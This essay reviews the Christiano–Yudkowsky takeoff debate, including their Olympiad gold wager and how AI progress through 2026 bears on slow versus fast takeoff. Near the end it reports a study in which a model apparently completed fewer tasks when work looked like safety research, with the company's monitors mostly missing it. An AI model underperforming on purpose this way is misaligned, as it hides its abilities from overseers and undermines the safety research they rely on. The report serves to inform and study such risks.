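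In the final terms, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that in at least one year from 2022 to 2025 an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that such an AI could solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, it was problem 3. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem, so only the gold medal was a real wager.

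Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting for credit as forecasters. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, because he gave that outcome 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. By his own probabilities, Yudkowsky could expect a net gain of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Christiano could expect about 0.04 bits by his. Neither expected to learn much from the result, because both thought AI would probably fail.

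Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won the mathematics wager. A reader objected that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. The wager compared a few hours of each man's thinking, and the number each gave was only loosely connected to his general view of AI.

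Another reader thought most deep learning researchers would put the chance of an AI winning gold above 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he wanted Yudkowsky to be the one making the unusual prediction. One commenter gave a probability of 30%. If an AI won gold, that commenter would outscore Yudkowsky by log₂(30/16), or 0.9 bits, nearly as much as Yudkowsky would outscore Christiano.

### What a loss would mean

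Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow growth in model size does. If so, AI could advance quickly once people made a serious effort.

But he also listed reasons why the wager was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous. Theorem proving had little economic value and hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, so a jump there wouldn't contradict his rule that jumps are rare in crowded fields. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. He thought many other questions would test their disagreement better, but they hadn't found one they answered differently.

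These two statements are in some tension. If an Olympiad gold is such weak evidence about continuity, it seems odd for it to raise the chance of a hard takeoff by 20 percentage points. The larger revision makes sense mainly as a response to being surprised. Christiano thought he understood the near future well enough that a gold medal should surprise him, and said that an AI winning one would suggest he was too sure of his forecasts in general.

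### Five problems out of six

In 2024 a specialised Google system, AlphaProof, scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, though it took longer than contestants are allowed. Christiano had said he wouldn't change his mind over a silver. Before the 2025 contest, he commented on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain how he would judge the bet. The AI had to exist by 15 July and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. It could write many draft proofs but had to choose one, and only complete solutions counted. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

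He added that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He said he had thought he might lose if a traditional theorem prover solved enough mechanical problems in a year with a low cutoff for gold. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that called for an improvised approach.

That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each entered a general-purpose language model. Both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, scoring 35 points, the cutoff for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects". OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof and agree on its score.

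Yudkowsky therefore won the wager. The Manifold question could resolve to yes only if one of the two men acknowledged the result, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that it had resolved "with Paul confirming". The 4% event didn't happen, because neither system solved Problem 6, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's definition because it was combinatorics. Christiano had said in 2022 that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. By that rule, he should raise his estimate from 30% to something below 50%.

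The research group Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result showed little new ability, because the exam was an unusual mix of five easier problems and one very hard one. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team and rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, gave the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and problem 6 a "brutal" 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. A year earlier, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American national contest. The new models could not show a slight improvement, because the only problem left was far harder.

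Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. Each model submitted one answer per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. But the proofs mostly followed obvious approaches. In problem 1, a human can see from a picture that removing a line along the side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this.

This makes the medal less impressive in July 2025, but it does less to defend Christiano's 2021 forecast. AlphaProof and Deep Think appeared after the wager and were part of the progress he had underestimated. The lopsided exam also only partly helped the AIs. It gave them five manageable problems, but they needed all five for the medal, whereas four can be enough in a harder year.

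Many other people had been surprised too. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes one series of forecasts whose median date for the first AI gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that people at a leading laboratory usually know what AI can do months before anyone else, but that this result surprised many of his colleagues.

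Gradualists can still find a pattern in AI's progress in mathematics. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, compared mathematics tests by how long a problem takes a top human. AI had moved from school word problems that take about 0.1 minutes to problems that take about one minute, then ten, and now about 100. These tenfold steps look like the steady climb Christiano would expect. But Wei described the sequence afterwards, and equal steps in difficulty don't imply equal steps in time. Forecasters in 2021 had no such trend from which to predict the date, which is close to what Yudkowsky had been saying about smooth trends.

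### "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally"

In April 2022, when the wager still had more than three years to run, Alexander declared the winner to be "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", based on what forecasters and readers thought. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, at 69%. The figure had fallen by about four points after the debate, which suggested to Alexander that Yudkowsky had persuaded some people.

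Christiano put the probability of a slow takeoff at about 70%. Before the debate, the forecasters were slightly more confident of one than he was, and afterward they almost exactly matched his estimate. Their forecast has the same weakness as the growth bet, because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be around to reward the forecasters who agreed with him.

Alexander's second piece of evidence doesn't support the first half of his verdict. Rafael Harth had asked readers of the published chat log to place themselves on a scale from 1, strongly for Christiano, to 9, strongly for Yudkowsky. The median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander called this similar to the Metaculus result, but only the direction is similar, because a median of 7 is on Yudkowsky's side. One sentence in Harth's results initially reversed the scale, which confused at least one reader, but the survey form had 1 as Christiano's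 end, as Alexander reported.

The poll is weak evidence because it had only 35 responses, and the mean moved less than the median, rising from 5.2 to 6.06. The people who answered had read the third in a series of long transcripts, so they were not a typical audience. One commenter also asked why anyone would expect readers to move towards Christiano, who had made almost no arguments in that log, while Yudkowsky had made many. By the time Christiano joined, the two were mostly trying to find a bet.

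Alexander ended with a comment by Raemon, who thought some people used Christiano's view as an excuse to believe in a rosier world. Raemon found a gradual takeoff potentially more frightening than a sudden one. Some people worried about AI hope to use the first very powerful system for a single decisive act that makes the world safe. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems could keep changing the balance of power, so no one could plan such an act assuming the world would stay roughly as it is. "Dumb, boring" AI might also kill everyone before a self-improving AI appeared. Even if people prevented that, they would still need a plan for the self-improving AI.

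Alexander concluded that people should prepare for both paths and worry about which is more likely only when preparing for one interferes with preparing for the other. That is sensible advice for a field that he thought lacked ideas more than other resources, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose between influencing governments and working on alignment theory.

### Replies from Alexander's readers

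In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, readers returned to AlphaGo. One accepted that its playing strength might have risen smoothly inside DeepMind over a few years, but thought this made Christiano's view useless, since someone can always find a straight line through the data afterwards. Another pointed out that steady private progress looks instantaneous to the public when a champion loses. This weakens one of the main reasons to find a slow takeoff reassuring, since governments can prepare only for progress they can see.

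A third reader argued that AlphaGo's progress was neither a sudden technical breakthrough nor a series of small improvements. Its main components, including tree search and neural networks, had been public for years, and DeepMind was the first to combine them well. Similarly, every component of general AI might be public and look harmless by itself until one organisation had the money and insight to put them together. This gives a concrete route to the kind of surprise Yudkowsky expects, without new physics or secret theory. Christiano would presumably answer that if enough companies were trying combinations, somebody would find a mediocre one first.

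Other readers doubted that the debate was worth having. One compared it to asking a doctor to diagnose cancer from a photograph of a small lump. A sensible doctor would ask for tests, and insisting that it's a matter of life and death wouldn't help. Others replied that nobody knew what the equivalent of a biopsy would be, and that a doctor who can't diagnose cancer from a photograph shouldn't tell the patient not to worry either.

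One sceptical reader expected that world output would never double in four years, let alone in one. The reader saw the debate as one between an extreme position and a "hyper-extreme" one, and thought the contrast made Christiano's look moderate when it wasn't. The reader worried more about an algorithm learning to profit by crashing the stock market, or about people using AI-powered drones to kill each other. Yudkowsky and Christiano's agreement that explosive growth is coming is not independent evidence for it. The Metaculus question Alexander relied on mostly doesn't test that assumption, because it is about which doubling will come first, and someone who expects neither has no natural answer.

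## How AI progress since 2022 bears on each side

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one bet, but while looking for others they said a lot about what they expected from coding tools, chip makers, self-driving cars and AI research. Five years later, most of those remarks can be checked.

### Coding assistants

OpenAI released Codex, its model for writing computer code, a month before the September 2021 debate. Yudkowsky thought it was surprisingly capable when it appeared. Christiano thought it was a far better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He expected its revenue to rise quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he couldn't justify being very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. But if he had to bet on some product's revenue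 jumping, he would pick one that regulators mostly leave alone, such as Codex or romantic chatbots.

Christiano's curve was much too low. It implied that Codex's income, starting at $10 million in 2021 and doubling yearly, would reach $320 million in 2026. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, put annualised revenue from Claude Code, the coding agent of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, at over $2.5 billion. That is nearly eight times the income implied for Codex, which would not have reached that level until 2029 at Christiano's rate.

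Growth was also abrupt. Claude Code went on general sale in May 2025, and Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue roughly doubled in a few months, from more than $500 million in September to $1 billion in November. A gradualist can fairly reply that programmers had been paying for weaker assistants since 2022, and that the industry's total revenue rose more smoothly than Claude Code's. Yudkowsky picked the right kind of product, though he offered it only as a possibility and gave no odds. Christiano correctly predicted that poor assistants would come first and that better ones would change how people program well before any catastrophe.

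### Trillions of dollars and Nvidia's lead

In the same log, Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to grow to trillions, largely in hope of future profit, and thought revenues would probably reach trillions too. Yudkowsky, who expected regulators to stand in the way, said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

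The money in AI has grown most of the way towards Christiano's figure of trillions of dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, November 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same period (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). At that rate, the two companies together earn about $108 billion a year, which is still far short of trillions. Spending is closer to that level. Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, about 93% of them to data centres (Xinhua, November 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*), so data centres are spending about $430 billion a year with Nvidia alone.

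Christiano also predicted that a rush to build chips would bid up the price of their inputs. In December 2026, the market researcher IDC was reported to estimate that AI takes about half of available memory-chip capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more as a result (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*).

He wrongly expected Nvidia's markup to shrink and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He believed Nvidia could charge ten times what its chips cost because few rivals had bothered with a small market, and he thought Google was catching up fast. He had made the same bet the year before and lost, when his other chip stocks rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. For the next bet, he offered to compare Nvidia with TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures its chips. By the end of 2025,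 Nvidia's share price had risen about eightfold since the debate and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit was $65.3 billion, or 56% of sales.

Yudkowsky made no counter-prediction here, so he gets no credit as a forecaster. But he did remark that such a markup was a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs", and his point is stronger now. Christiano's rule is that heavy investment closes gaps between competitors, yet Nvidia has kept its lead for five years in perhaps the most lucrative market in the world, while some of the richest companies tried to overtake it.

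### Cars, permits and world growth

In late 2021 Yudkowsky tentatively guessed that AI would kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. If "commercialised" covers paid rides, he was wrong. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Alexander's version of the forecast is still open, because it was about the average person buying a self-driving car, not riding in one.

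Yudkowsky's reason was that governments would keep the cars off the road, and the record on that is mixed. Cities let Waymo in, but in November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had found in its own analysis of more than 270 million miles that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

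Christiano was less optimistic about self-driving cars than his general outlook might suggest. When he and Yudkowsky discussed them again in November 2021, Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. He gave Waymo a 10% chance of having reached about half of the big American cities if Tesla did not succeed. Those figures imply a 60% chance that neither would happen, which was the outcome.

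The growth figures show little sign of any of this. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated 2025 world growth at 3.2% and forecast 3.1% for 2026. At 3.1% a year, output rises by 13% in four years and takes about 23 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff requires output to double in four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year. If growth is 3.1% in 2026, it would have to average about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 for a four-year doubling to finish by the end of 2029.

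Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay flat right up to the end, but growth would also look flat at an early stage of Christiano's path. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about a thousandth of world output. In the model where AI output triples every year, total output grows by only 2% in the year that ends three years before the first one-year doubling begins. So ordinary growth today rules out very little about the early 2030s.

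### The crowded centre of the field

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. An earlier DeepMind program, MuZero, had trained on 200 million, so the gain in data efficiency could have been as large as 2,000-fold, and Yudkowsky thought it might straightforwardly falsify Christiano's view. Gwern then estimated the real gain at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, which made another fourfold gain unremarkable. DeepMind soon published similar work. Yudkowsky conceded a point to Christiano, partly because he had rushed to share exciting news before checking the comparison.

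During that exchange Christiano said that big AI applications arising from clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view. He agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from a mainstream line of research, with more work on it than language models had in 2021. Progress so far has fit that view. The strongest systems of 2026 descend from those language models, and they come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have some of the largest budgets in the field. Yudkowsky had found this imaginable but a little less likely than a path outside the mainstream, and he could still be right about the last step to transformative AI.

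### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on AI doing research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Public models could manage about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks. The earlier rates in the table come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which noted that 2025 had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

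| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10-fold |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, the table looks like Christiano's picture of research that speeds up gradually. The gains are also uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky's central idea is that general intelligence has a core that starts working once enough pieces are in place. If that had already happened, one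 would expect judgement to improve along with coding.

A second study comes closer to a direct test. In 2021 Christiano named as a milestone the point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive, and Yudkowsky wondered what would count as reaching it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for something very similar inside one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

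This partial automation arrived before AI could do the whole job, as Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky had said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. He had not ruled out AI helping a little first, but he would not have been surprised by a powerful prototype whose predecessors had never automated much research. Such a prototype now looks less likely.

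The finding covers only one company, and the range is wide enough to include a fairly modest effect. The evidence is also less public than a believer in warning signs would like, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders learned that research had sped up, but they cannot check much of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) addresses the fear that AI might hide what it can do. It found that the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when the work looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

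METR's report changed forecasts abruptly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was moving at about 65% of the pace in their group's 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI good enough to replace its entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

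So people who study AI progress for a living shifted their forecasts by a year or more within three months, although the measured trend had no obvious break. This is a mild version of Yudkowsky's warning that smooth progress can still surprise people. Others were less swayed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

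### Mathematics after the Olympiad

In 2021 Christiano guessed, "almost without any thinking", that by 2026 automated provers would solve about 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and one type of inequality. An internal OpenAI model has since disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026).

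These results did have forerunners. AI won a silver medal at the Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Someone following these scores could have seen that AI was approaching research mathematics, but not which famous problem it would solve, or that it would solve one only ten months after the Olympiad gold.

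For working mathematicians, the change has felt more like a jump. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. AI's mathematical ability seems to have risen steeply but continuously, crossing the level of professional research within a year, and the consequences came almost all at once.

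Christiano could once plausibly explain jumps in mathematics by the lack of investment in it. That explanation is weaker now that the leading companies compete over it. But mathematics is also unusually easy for AI to practise, because a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would be only mildly surprised by impressive results without general intelligence in fields with good opportunities for self-play or enormous datasets. The 2026 proofs may partly be results of this kind, so they are weaker evidence that AI has the core of general intelligence he describes than their difficulty suggests.

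### Early is different from sudden

Much of this evidence shows that AI came sooner than Christiano expected. He had already said so about mathematics before the 2025 Olympiad. But when powerful AI arrives is a separate question from how long the run-up to it takes. Someone who expected a ten-year run-up ending in 2045 would be 15 years off on the date if a ten-year run-up ended in 2030 instead, but still right about the length. Yudkowsky has also been wrong about dates, and said in November 2021 that years of arguing with Hanson had left him much too conservative about when AI would arrive.

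Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, applies this distinction to the news from Anthropic. He now thinks AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he had believed, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. For that to happen, better AI must supply more research labour, that labour must lead to more effective research, and the research must produce better AI again.

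The first link now looks much stronger to him, because a modest improvement in AI brought a large increase in useful labour. He has changed his mind less about the second. Research has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still slow research later. The third looks somewhat stronger, because some recent gains came from research getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

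The two questions do affect each other, though. Christiano's test is measured in calendar years, and building power stations and getting permits don't automatically become faster when AI research does. If the whole climb takes two years instead of ten, world output has little time to respond. In the September log, Yudkowsky raised the case where things "feel crazy" in the AI field and the world ends less than four years later, before the economy has doubled. Christiano replied that it would depend on what "crazy" meant, and suggested it could mean Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research.

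The industry is now near that point. If the November forecasts are right and superhuman AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, it will follow a few years of obvious progress that hardly affected world growth. That would probably count as fast by Christiano's test if the economy then grew explosively straight away, or slow if robots and factories took most of a decade to catch up. Neither outcome would match Yudkowsky's path, because AI would have been an enormous business and a major contributor to its own development before it became superhuman.

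Alexander has moved towards this middle position. In 2022 he sided with Christiano and saw no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A year later, reviewing Davidson's model, he wrote that everything would happen faster than people think. He wanted AI companies to decide in advance when they would stop and reassess safety, since progress would be speeding up just as it became most dangerous. He thought Davidson's guess that investors would start taking AI seriously in 2034 was already far too late.

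In April 2025, Alexander and his co-writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that forecasters now use as a yardstick. In it, AI goes from being able to do all of a company's programming to superintelligence within a year. They later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. As Christiano expects, each AI in the scenario speeds up work on the next, but people have little more time than Yudkowsky would expect.

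In his recent writing, Yudkowsky treats the speed of takeoff as irrelevant to whether people survive it, so little of the progress since 2022 would change his conclusion. Christiano still thinks the length of the run-up matters a great deal. His later estimate of 40–50% for a fast takeoff already allowed for a run-up about this short, because most of the fast takeoffs he has in mind only narrowly fail his test for a slow one.
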